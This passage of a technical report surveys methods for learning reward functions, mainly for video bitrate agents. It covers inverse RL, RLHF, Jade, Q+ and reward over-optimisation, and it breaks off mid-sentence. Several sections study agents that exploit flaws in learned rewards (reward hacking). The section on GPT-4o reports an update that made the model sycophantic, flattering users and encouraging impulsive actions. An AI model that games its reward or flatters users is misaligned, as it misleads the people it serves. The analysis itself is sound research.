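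Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum-entropy method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and predicted the rest. For comparison, they also tested a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, which is in effect a hand-written reward. Its predictions matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 43.1% of trips, compared with 46.6% for a maximum-margin method and 53.0% for the maximum-entropy method.

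This directly compares a hand-written reward with learned ones on decisions that real people made, but it measures only how well each reward predicts those decisions. If drivers take a road out of habit and would be happier on another, a model that predicts the habit scores higher. The weights are easy to read, and include a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made of many short streets.

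### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward at all. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy alongside a second neural network called a discriminator. The discriminator sees a state and an action and estimates D(s, a), the probability that they came from the learner instead of the expert. The two networks pull this quantity in opposite directions:

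E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first average is over the learner's behaviour and the second over the expert's. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Updating the discriminator to distinguish the learner from the expert raises the total, while updating the policy to make the learner's actions more like the expert's lowers it.

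On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and it matched the expert on the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body. The experts were themselves agents trained on known rewards, so these tests provide little evidence about imitating people.

During training, the learner tries to minimise log D, but this temporary signal can't serve as a lasting description of what the expert wants. For each pair of state and action, the best possible discriminator outputs the learner's share of the pair's total frequency across learner and expert, so when the learner behaves exactly like the expert, D is ½ everywhere and every action gets the same score. In practice the match is imperfect, and the scores reflect the remaining differences between learner and expert. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reward that a designer can readily inspect,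 correct or reuse.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The same demonstrations can fit many different rewards. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Zero is always in that set, and they had to add a rule for choosing among the rest. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the aim is a reward that clearly separates desired policies from undesired ones. Choosing the largest margin or the highest entropy is also a rule of this kind. These rules always produce an answer, but it depends partly on the rule as well as on the expert's behaviour.

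Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what stays unknown after unlimited demonstrations. The answer depends on how the demonstrator chooses.

If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the demonstrations show which actions are best in the states the demonstrator visits, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. In states the demonstrator never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile.

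As with raters, demonstrators who make mistakes can reveal more. A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to

e^(βA(s, a))

where A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the value of the best one, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the others. A higher β means fewer mistakes. Unlimited data from such a demonstrator leave only two freedoms, if the observer knows β. One is potential-based shaping. The other is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. The same is true of a version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with randomness.

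Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity that remains with either kind of demonstrator is harmless if the designer only wants the best policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place.

### Moving to a new environment

An error in an inferred reward can start to matter when the connection changes. For the consistent viewer, who always picked 3 megabits per second, the maximum-margin method gave a penalty of 2.25 per second of stalling. Suppose the true penalty is 4. On the original connection, 6 megabits per second causes a two-second stall, and both penalties favour 3, so the error does no harm. On a slightly faster connection, the stall lasts only one second. Choosing 6 then scores 6 − 2.25 = 3.75 with the inferred penalty, which beats 3, but only 6 − 4 = 2 with the true one. An agent trained on the inferred reward would therefore choose 6 and stall playback, even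 though the viewer would prefer 3.

Changes in the discount factor can cause the same trouble. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the demonstrator and the new agent use different discount factors, however close, the inferred reward can be as far from the true reward as the true reward's exact opposite is.

Suppose the demonstrator in Murphy's column of cells has a discount factor of 0.9, and IRL returns the true reward plus a shaping term that gives cell 2 a potential of −10 and every other cell 0. At 0.9 the term cancels out, so nobody could detect it from behaviour. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, it no longer cancels, and each entry into cell 2 leaves a surplus of (0.9 − 0.95) × (−10) = 0.5. An agent that starts in cell 1 and walks straight down now earns about 1.40, while one that steps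 back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns about 5.13. If the gap between the discount factors were a tenth as large, a potential ten times larger would leave the same 0.5.

A potential of −10 is strange in a task whose only reward is 1, and an algorithm that favours small weights would probably not return it. The theorem therefore shows that transfer isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't predict failure in typical cases. Whether a learned reward transfers depends largely on which rewards the algorithm favours when several fit the data equally well, and the designer may never have considered that choice.

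The designer can reduce this ambiguity by collecting more varied demonstrations. For example, if the viewer still picks 3 on the faster connection, the penalty must be above 3. Skalse and colleagues note that data from several environments can remove ambiguity that no amount of data from a single environment would.

### Wrong assumptions about rationality

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses. In practice, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) relies on an assumption about how what people do relates to what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong, even when the data seem conclusive.

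Suppose a viewer would give up 4 megabits per second to avoid a second of stalling, but doesn't realise that picking 6 megabits per second instead of 3 will cause a two-second stall. The viewer picks 6 every time and is annoyed every time. An algorithm that assumes the viewer foresaw the stall concludes that 6 − 2w is at least 3, so w, the penalty per second of stalling, is at most 1.5 when it should be 4. Seeing more of these choices only makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong estimate. An agent trained on this reward will also pick 6, because the reward scores 6 with the stall at least as high as 3 without it.

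The choice between two models of a roughly rational driver can lead an analyst to infer a preference that drivers don't have. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. An alternative model, in which the driver chooses at each junction according to the best route from there, gives the separate route one half and the others a quarter each. If real drivers split evenly among the three routes, an analyst who uses the junction model will infer that the separate route is worse by ln 2, or about 0.69 points, because only a third of drivers take it and the model predicts half when the routes are equally good.

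Skalse and Abate prove which mistakes each standard model can tolerate:

- A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none.
- The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β, because this only multiplies the whole reward by a constant.
- It also still finds the right best policies if the demonstrator makes mistakes in some other pattern, as long as the best action in each state is the one they take most often.

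The last condition leaves a fair amount of room for careless mistakes but little for consistent ones, like those of the viewer who never sees the stall coming. None of the standard models is robust to an error about the demonstrator's discount factor or about how the environment works. Yet IRL usually assumes a constant discount factor, while a large body of research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that a day's delay matters a lot to them today but hardly at all a year from now.

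Skalse and Abate also prove that a small deviation from the assumed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They note that the proof depends on demonstrators who barely care about anything, since tiny changes in such a person's choices can reverse their apparent preferences, and they expect such cases to be unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors but better models reduced them, so the theorems aren't a reason to stop improving the model.

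People's preferences are hard to separate from their deviations from rationality when both are learned from the same data. A viewer who maximises a reward R makes exactly the same choices as one who always does the worst thing possible according to −R. According to Skalse and Abate, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that preferring the simplest combined explanation doesn't solve this, because degenerate explanations always remain. Choosing between the explanations requires information from outside the behaviour. For the viewer above, a single question about whether they expected the stall would be enough.

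### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a form of behaviour, and *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a method for inferring the intended reward from it. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a formula if a robot following it would do well, by the true reward, in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

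V is the expected true value of the robot's behaviour in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Inverting this with Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward.

For example, Alice tests her robot on a map with no lava and two routes to the target, one over five cells of dirt and one over three cells of grass. She writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass and doesn't mention lava, so it counts as 0. The robot takes the dirt route. Suppose it initially considered four possible true rewards equally likely, all of which give −1 for dirt. Suppose also that β is 1, and that half of the formulas Alice might have written lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route.

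| True value of grass | True value of lava | Dirt path | Grass path | Chance that Alice writes a formula leading to the dirt path | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0 | −5 | −9 | 98% | 45% |
| −3 | −20 | −5 | −9 | 98% | 45% |
| −1 | 0 | −5 | −3 | 12% | 5% |
| −1 | −20 | −5 | −3 | 12% | 5% |

The formula is strong evidence that Alice dislikes grass, raising the probability from 50% to about 89%. The 0 she wrote for lava leaves the probability that lava is terrible at 50%, because any other number would have led to the same behaviour on her map.

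On a new map, the straight route crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six cells of dirt. A robot that takes the formula literally scores the straight route at −2 and the detour at −6, and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward it still considers possible. Under that reward, the straight route scores −22 and the detour still scores −6, so the robot takes the detour.

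Planning for the worst case can fail when candidate rewards are scored from different baselines. If every route gained 30 points under the rewards that penalise lava, the detour would still beat the straight route under those rewards, 24 to 8. But the worst scores would now come from the rewards that ignore lava, which give the straight route −2 and the detour −6, so the robot would cross the lava. Measuring every candidate reward from a common reference prevents this. In the researchers' tests, the best reference was the robot's typical behaviour on the training map.

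In simulations, robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they had a simple indicator for each type of terrain. They also coped with a version of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings for lava afterwards. The robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise, because it can't tell which sensor Alice meant to trust. The task was much harder when the robot first had to classify the terrain from raw measurements, since it could mistake lava for the target.

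The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice had never mentioned. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the original version allows only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the weighted sum for the written reward but lets the true reward take other forms, as long as the robot can update its beliefs about it.

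A more basic worry is that this inference assumes the written reward works in the environment the designer had in mind. More than half of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote a reward whose best policy failed at the task they were given. A robot that treated those rewards as evidence would draw the wrong conclusions, and a high β would make it more certain of them.

For video, the method would help an agent recognise when to distrust the stall penalty. If engineers had tested their formula only on connections too fast to stall, μ would be like the 0 for lava, a value that testing never checked, and the agent would avoid stalls on slow connections until it knew more. This caution would give a less sharp picture to viewers who would rather accept an occasional stall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Doing so would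 reduce the agent's uncertainty instead of only working around it.

### Evidence from networking

Liu and colleagues argue that users' goals in future networks are too complex to write down, and they list nine studies that apply IRL or GAIL to networks. They report that one GAIL system used half as much transmission power as ordinary reinforcement learning, and another raised total data rates by 20%. They also report that a maximum-entropy method for allocating power came within 1% of the expert it learned from.

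These results support the argument less strongly than they appear to, because the objective was never in doubt. Engineers can measure transmission power and data rate and write them directly into a reward. The demonstrations helped the agent find a good solution by giving it an example of one. This is useful, but it leaves open whether IRL can discover what users value.

A study by Konar and colleagues on spreading traffic evenly across a network comes closer. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to model quality of experience, and report a 32% improvement. Good demonstrations are hard to collect in this setting, so the algorithm first ranks the available behaviour by established objective metrics, then learns from the ranking. If those metrics leave out something users care about, the learned reward probably will too, because the ranking is based on them.

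Two of the other studies infer the goals of machines. Parras and colleagues use GAIL to defend connected devices against attackers that trained their own strategies with reinforcement learning. Snow and colleagues infer the objective of each radar in a group, but first check whether the signals are Pareto optimal, meaning that no radar could do better without another doing worse. Machines that optimise an explicit objective fit the assumptions of IRL much better than people do. The radar check also tests part of those assumptions, while a designer who wants to learn from viewers has no equally simple test.

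### The prompt-editing case study

Liu and colleagues also ran their own comparison, in which a service uses Stable Diffusion v2 to generate images from short requests such as "a city with a car". The service can first rewrite each request in one of seven ways, and an agent has to learn which rewrite gives the best picture.

One agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward from ImageReward, a model that scores the aesthetic quality of generated images. The other learned by GAIL from expert data based on 50 requests. Every rewrite was applied to each request, and the language model GPT-4 scored the resulting images while playing an experienced user. GPT-4 was also given ten documents on computer vision, image generation and painting. The GAIL agent's choices raised image quality by 0.33 on average, and the ImageReward agent's by 0.1.

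GPT-4 also graded these final results, so the GAIL agent was graded by the same model it had learned from. It had even received GPT-4's scores as its description of the state. The other agent had learned from a different evaluator. The GAIL agent's win is unsurprising and doesn't show which images people would prefer.

The study also doesn't test a hand-written reward. ImageReward is a learned metric, so both agents followed learned judgements of quality, and the agent that did better was trained on judgements from the same source used to evaluate them both. A fairer test of the claim that IRL beats manual design would include a hand-written formula, take its demonstrations from real users and have other users grade the images.

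The task also needs little of what makes IRL distinctive. Liu and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward of each choice matters. The expert data includes a score for every image, so an agent could learn to predict GPT-4's score for each of the seven rewrites and pick the highest. It would learn from ratings without inferring a goal from anyone's behaviour.

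## Learning rewards from ratings and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can do the task well. Few viewers could choose a good bitrate every four seconds, but most can say which of two finished sessions they preferred. A designer can collect these judgements, fit a reward function that predicts them, and train an agent on that function. Developers of language models call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

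### The Bradley–Terry model

RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, whose fitted rewards follow the Borda count when raters disagree. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplifies its formula for two options i and j, with rewards rᵢ and rⱼ, to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6 and the model predicts a 65% chance that a judge prefers the first option. Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither the difference nor the prediction. Doubling both rewards raises the difference to 1.2 and the prediction to 77%.

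To fit the rewards, the training algorithm minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln P(chosen option beats rejected option)

If the predicted chance that the judge picks the first option is 65%, the loss is 0.44 when the judge picks it and 1.04 when the judge picks the second. Training on each answer also changes the difference between the two rewards, and less likely answers change it more. The gradient has size 0.35 when the judge picks the first option, which raises the difference, and 0.65 when the judge picks the second, which lowers it. If 65 out of 100 judges pick the first option, these changes cancel out and the difference stays at 0.6.

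When judges compare clips of equal length, their choices can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because it raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. That constant can still change which policy is best. In Murphy's column of cells, adding 0.2 to every reward made it best never to finish. For a video of fixed length the constant is harmless, since every policy delivers the same number of pieces.

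### Teaching a backflip by comparison

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to deep reinforcement learning, where the agent and the reward function are both large neural networks. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but for much simpler tasks.

Their system does three things at once. It trains the agent using the current estimate of the reward. It also selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Finally, it keeps refitting the reward network to all the answers so far, treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards for its steps.

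Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of any answer then never exceeds 95%, so one mistake by a rater can't cause a huge change in the rewards.

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question. The agent learned most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks in the study from between 15 minutes and 5 hours of feedback. It never saw the real reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its experience. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task that has no obvious reward function.

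The researchers also found that people had to keep answering while the agent learned. When an agent discovers a trick that earns a high learned reward, the trick shows up in new clips and people can mark it down. Researchers have usually built learned rewards for video by fitting them once to a fixed set of old ratings, which doesn't allow this correction.

### Jade and the learned video score

Jade, the 2023 system from Huang and colleagues, applies RLHF to choosing bitrates. It learns from the SQoE-IV ratings but uses only each viewer's ranking of the sessions, so differences in how viewers use the rating scale don't affect it. For each pair of sessions, it uses the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that pulls the two scores together when the viewer rated the sessions equally.

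Huang and colleagues fitted two models this way. One is a linear formula with four weights, for picture quality (measured by VMAF), stall time, rises in quality and falls in quality. The other is a small neural network that takes the VMAF, bitrate and stall time of each of the last seven pieces. They then checked how often each score ordered two sessions as an individual viewer had:

| Score | Agreement with viewers |
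| --- | --- |
| Pensieve's formula | 61% |
| Jade's linear model | 67% |
| Mean opinion score | 72% |
| Jade's neural network | 75% |

No shared score can match 100% of viewers' preferences, because viewers disagree. If 60% of them prefer one session to another, the best possible shared score matches the preference of that 60%.

A model could predict viewers' choices better than the average of their own ratings does, because the average also reflects how strongly people feel. In the earlier example with ten viewers, six preferred session X, but session Y had the higher mean rating. Ranking by the mean matches only four viewers' preferences, while a model that learned from their choices would rank X first, as the other six did.

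The 75% may be somewhat too high, because the network had probably seen many of the test sessions during training, in other pairs. Huang and colleagues trained on 5.77 million pairs and tested on 1.44 million, an almost exact 80/20 split. If they had set aside a random fifth of the sessions, pairs made up only of those sessions would have been about a twenty-fifth of the total.

### When longer stalls score higher

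The network's score is the most accurate of the four, but it sometimes went up as the stall got longer, an error the linear model can't make. This happened when VMAF was very low, at 10 out of 100, and something similar happened at a VMAF of 80 when the stall lasted about 0.8 seconds. The training doesn't prevent this, and a flexible model can take almost any shape where it has few ratings to learn from.

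An agent that optimises the score will find such places. Huang and colleagues used the network in a version of MPC, which picks bitrates by planning five pieces ahead. Its stall ratio, the share of time lost to stalls, was 11.47%, almost twice that of the same planner with the linear model. The researchers treat anything above 5% as unacceptable.

A reinforcement learning agent trained only on the network did better, with a stall ratio of 4.1%. However, its average score from the network was 21% lower than that of an agent trained on the linear model, which had never seen the network's score. This isn't over-optimisation, because the agent didn't do well even on the proxy. It seems to have got stuck because the network's score is too uneven to be a good guide early in training.

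Jade's repair is to blend the two models:

reward = ω × linear score + (1 − ω) × network score

The weight ω measures how undecided the agent is. It equals the entropy of the agent's bitrate choice divided by the highest possible entropy. An untrained agent that picks among six bitrates at random has ω = 1 and learns only from the linear model. Once it gives one bitrate a 90% chance and each of the others 2%, ω falls to about 0.27 and the network supplies most of the reward. The linear model steers the agent towards sensible behaviour, where the network has more data and its finer judgements are more reliable. Jade also practises more on the network recordings where the agent is least decided, which keeps the linear model's weight high there.

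In Huang and colleagues' tests, the blend scored about 25% higher than either model alone. However, ω measures the agent's confidence, and an agent can be confident when the network is wrong. The blend makes this less likely but doesn't check for it.

Across the simulated connections, Jade beat every other algorithm on the network's score. On fast connections, it improved on the standard planner by only 0.2% in picture quality, 1.14% in stall ratio and 1.9% in smoothness, yet its score from the network was 36% higher. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network captures the timing of stalls and quality changes, which totals leave out. This is plausible, since viewers care about timing. But an agent that had learned to exploit errors in the network's scoring would produce the same result, and only a test with viewers could distinguish the two explanations.

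### Q+ and scores that never reward stalling

Unlike Jade, Q+ (Jiang et al., 2025) fits a separate model to each viewer, learns how strong preferences are, and ensures that a longer stall never raises the score.

Suppose a viewer rates sessions A, B and C at 90, 50 and 45. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 preserve the order but make the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C. An agent using these rewards would be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, although the gamble has an average rating of 67.5, compared with 50 for B. Q+ therefore also compares the gaps, noting that the one between A and B is larger than the one between B and C, and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the gaps as well as to the sessions. It uses only the order of the gaps because a viewer's raw scores change between sittings.

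The third change is a monotonic network. Its inputs include the negative of each piece's stall time, and no weight on the path from those inputs to the final score can be negative, so reducing a stall never lowers the score. Improving the picture quality of a single piece can create a visible jump that the viewer dislikes, so the network rules out a lower score only when every recent piece improves by the same amount.

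Jiang and colleagues tested the models on the SQoE-IV ratings, averaging over all the raters:

| Model | Agreement on which session is better | Agreement on which gap is larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pensieve's formula | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Jade's linear model | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Personal linear model | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Personal network, no constraint | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Personal monotonic network (Q+) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

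(Huang and colleagues put Pensieve's formula at 61% on the same ratings, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.)

Giving each viewer their own weights in a linear formula hardly helped, raising agreement from 0.71 to 0.72. Almost all of the improvement came from giving the personal model a more flexible form. This suggests that keeping the familiar formula and adjusting only its weights for each person would not be enough.

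The monotonic constraint didn't improve agreement with the ratings, and it made agreement on the gaps slightly worse. Its benefit appeared only when an agent optimised the score. Without the constraint, the network gave high scores to some sessions with long stalls or very poor pictures. Removing the constraint harmed the trained agent more than any other change the researchers tried. So a designer can't choose a reward model by its accuracy on ratings alone, because two equally accurate models can differ in how they score the bad sessions an agent could exploit.

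Q+ also needs few ratings from the viewer. After each period of use, a simulated viewer rated five sessions, and the system then updated the personal model and retrained the agent. After three rounds, or 15 ratings, Q+ outperformed all its competitors, and its overall advantage ranged from 5.69% to 29.39%.

The simulated viewers were monotonic networks that Jiang and colleagues had fitted to the ratings of eight people. This gave an advantage to a learner that was also constrained to be monotonic, so the test exaggerates how much the constraint would help with real viewers. Both teams evaluated their systems in simulation with their own learned models, and no new viewers watched the results.

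### A live test in Microsoft Teams

A Microsoft experiment on bandwidth estimation in video calls did reach real users. The bandwidth estimator estimates how much data the connection can carry, and the app sets the audio and video bitrates to match. Overestimates lead to frozen video and garbled speech, while underestimates waste capacity that could have improved the picture.

Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, built the reward in two stages. People rated audio and video samples for quality, and the researchers trained one model to predict the audio ratings and another to predict the video ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.951 for audio and 0.985 for video. But these models were too demanding to run on users' devices, and the audio model needed the sound of the call itself, which would violate users' privacy. The researchers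 therefore trained simpler models to reproduce the first models' scores from technical data such as packet loss, resolution and freezes. The final reward is

reward = α × audio score + (1 − α) × video score

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that engineers can adjust to suit the application or its users. The learned models replace hand-written formulas for sound and picture, but engineers still set the weight between the two by hand.

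The agent learned from about a million recorded calls controlled by an older, rule-based estimator. It learned to imitate the recorded actions that led to better scores than usual. This avoids experimenting on people's calls and gives the agent little reason to try unfamiliar behaviour, where the learned scores might be wrong.

The live test lasted two weeks and covered more than 25 million calls, each randomly assigned to the old estimator or the new one:

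| Measure | Old estimator | New estimator | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned audio score (out of 5) | 4.4701 | 4.4702 | +0.00% |
| Learned video score (out of 5) | 4.1700 | 4.1721 | +0.05% |
| Share of rated calls that users called poor | 1.80% | 1.60% | −11.41% |

The last row is the most important because its ratings came from users and were not used in the reward. Khairy and colleagues had also chosen it in advance as their main measure. It covers only calls that users chose to rate, and the result is statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.022).

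The learned scores barely moved while complaints fell by a ninth, but these results are compatible. If one call in 500 improved by a full point and the rest stayed the same, the average score would rise by 0.002, about as much as the video score did. The share of poor calls could fall by 0.2 percentage points, as it did. Most calls were already good, so an average over all calls is a poor way to detect a drop in bad ones.

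The test compared the system with a rule-based estimator, not with the same agent trained on a hand-written reward. It is therefore good evidence that the whole system improved calls, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the learned reward and how much from the new algorithm.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A learned reward is a proxy, and an agent can over-optimise it like any other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation also changes what the system produces, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that was accurate on the original outputs may be inaccurate on the new ones.

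*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model can produce three outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is partly based on something irrelevant that the third output has a lot of, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output gets the highest score. Suppose the model originally produces them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model, and the best policy then produces each output in proportion to its original probability times e^(reward/λ). Lowering λ means optimising harder:

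| λ | Share of the worst output | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No optimisation | 1% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 48% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.002 | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward scores the two common outputs correctly. A test on the original model's outputs would barely detect the error, since only one in a hundred of those outputs reveals it.

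In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

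They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero if the new policy behaves exactly like the original and grows as the two move apart. One method they tested was best-of-n, where the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d × (α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

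Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

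Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then the true reward rises half as much as the proxy and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies' errors must be of some other kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and fall. A proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, and other errors can make the true reward fall from the start or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the errors favour particular behaviour.

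Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because learning from comparisons is like picking the best of a random sample. The tallest person in a group of 1,000 is usually taller than the tallest in a group of 100, but not by much. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data allows only 37% more improvement. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow with the logarithm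 of the number of relevant comparisons, since less optimisation wastes data and more risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the peak gold score followed the square root of the logarithm very closely. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Their data clearly rule out a gain proportional to the number of comparisons, or even to its square root. Both this study and Gao's used another model as the gold standard, so neither measured what people would have thought of the responses.

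Over-optimisation also happens when a language model grades responses against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with a cheap model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the same test responses. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the cheap judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

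Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16 points, but its average late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did continuously, also slows over-optimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, each further round brings a smaller gain.

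### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

Sometimes a learned reward predicts people's ratings correctly, but the ratings are a poor guide to what users value. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

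OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

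This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The ratings were probably one cause among several. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

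A viewer who rates a stalled video badly is reporting the experience the provider wants to improve, but a thumbs-up for flattering advice shows that the answer was pleasant to read, which may have little to do with whether the advice was good. Collecting more ratings would make the reward model better at predicting approval, and an agent trained on it would become better at winning approval.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for a similar reason. The new model did well in a trial with a small share of users, but the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it favoured much the same qualities as the new reward. None of the other pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision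 and said it would block future launches over such concerns even when trial results look good.

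## Watch time and clicks as measures of experience

Few viewers rate what they watch, but every streaming service records when they stop watching. Clicks, comments, watch time and similar records of use are known as engagement. Services collect these records from their real users instead of a panel, without asking any questions. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, designers of recommender systems turned to these signals because it was hard to get people to rate every post they read or film they watched.

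### A better score without more watching

Kuaishou is a short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it. Jia and colleagues used it to check whether the linear video formula predicts how long people watch. For five days they compared the platform's usual adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm with two variants, one tuned for a sharper picture and one for less stalling. They set the formula's stall penalty to the highest possible quality score, as in Pensieve's linear version.

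The variant tuned for less stalling scored best on the formula, but people didn't watch more with it. Each of the three algorithms had the highest watch time at some point in the trial, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks. The algorithms differed by only about 0.5% in picture quality and at most 2% in stall time, and more than 90% of Kuaishou's users have no stalls on a given day. Even if the formula weighted stalls perfectly, cutting stall time by 2% would hardly change total watch time when so few users experience stalls. The trial does suggest that once a service runs well, a higher score may not measurably change what viewers do.

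### When viewers leave

Total watch time also depends heavily on what the videos are about. Jia and colleagues therefore turned to the exit rate, which is the chance that a viewer leaves during a given piece of video. It provides an observation for every piece instead of one for every day. In logs of 1.5 million playbacks, the three parts of the linear formula had very different effects on it:

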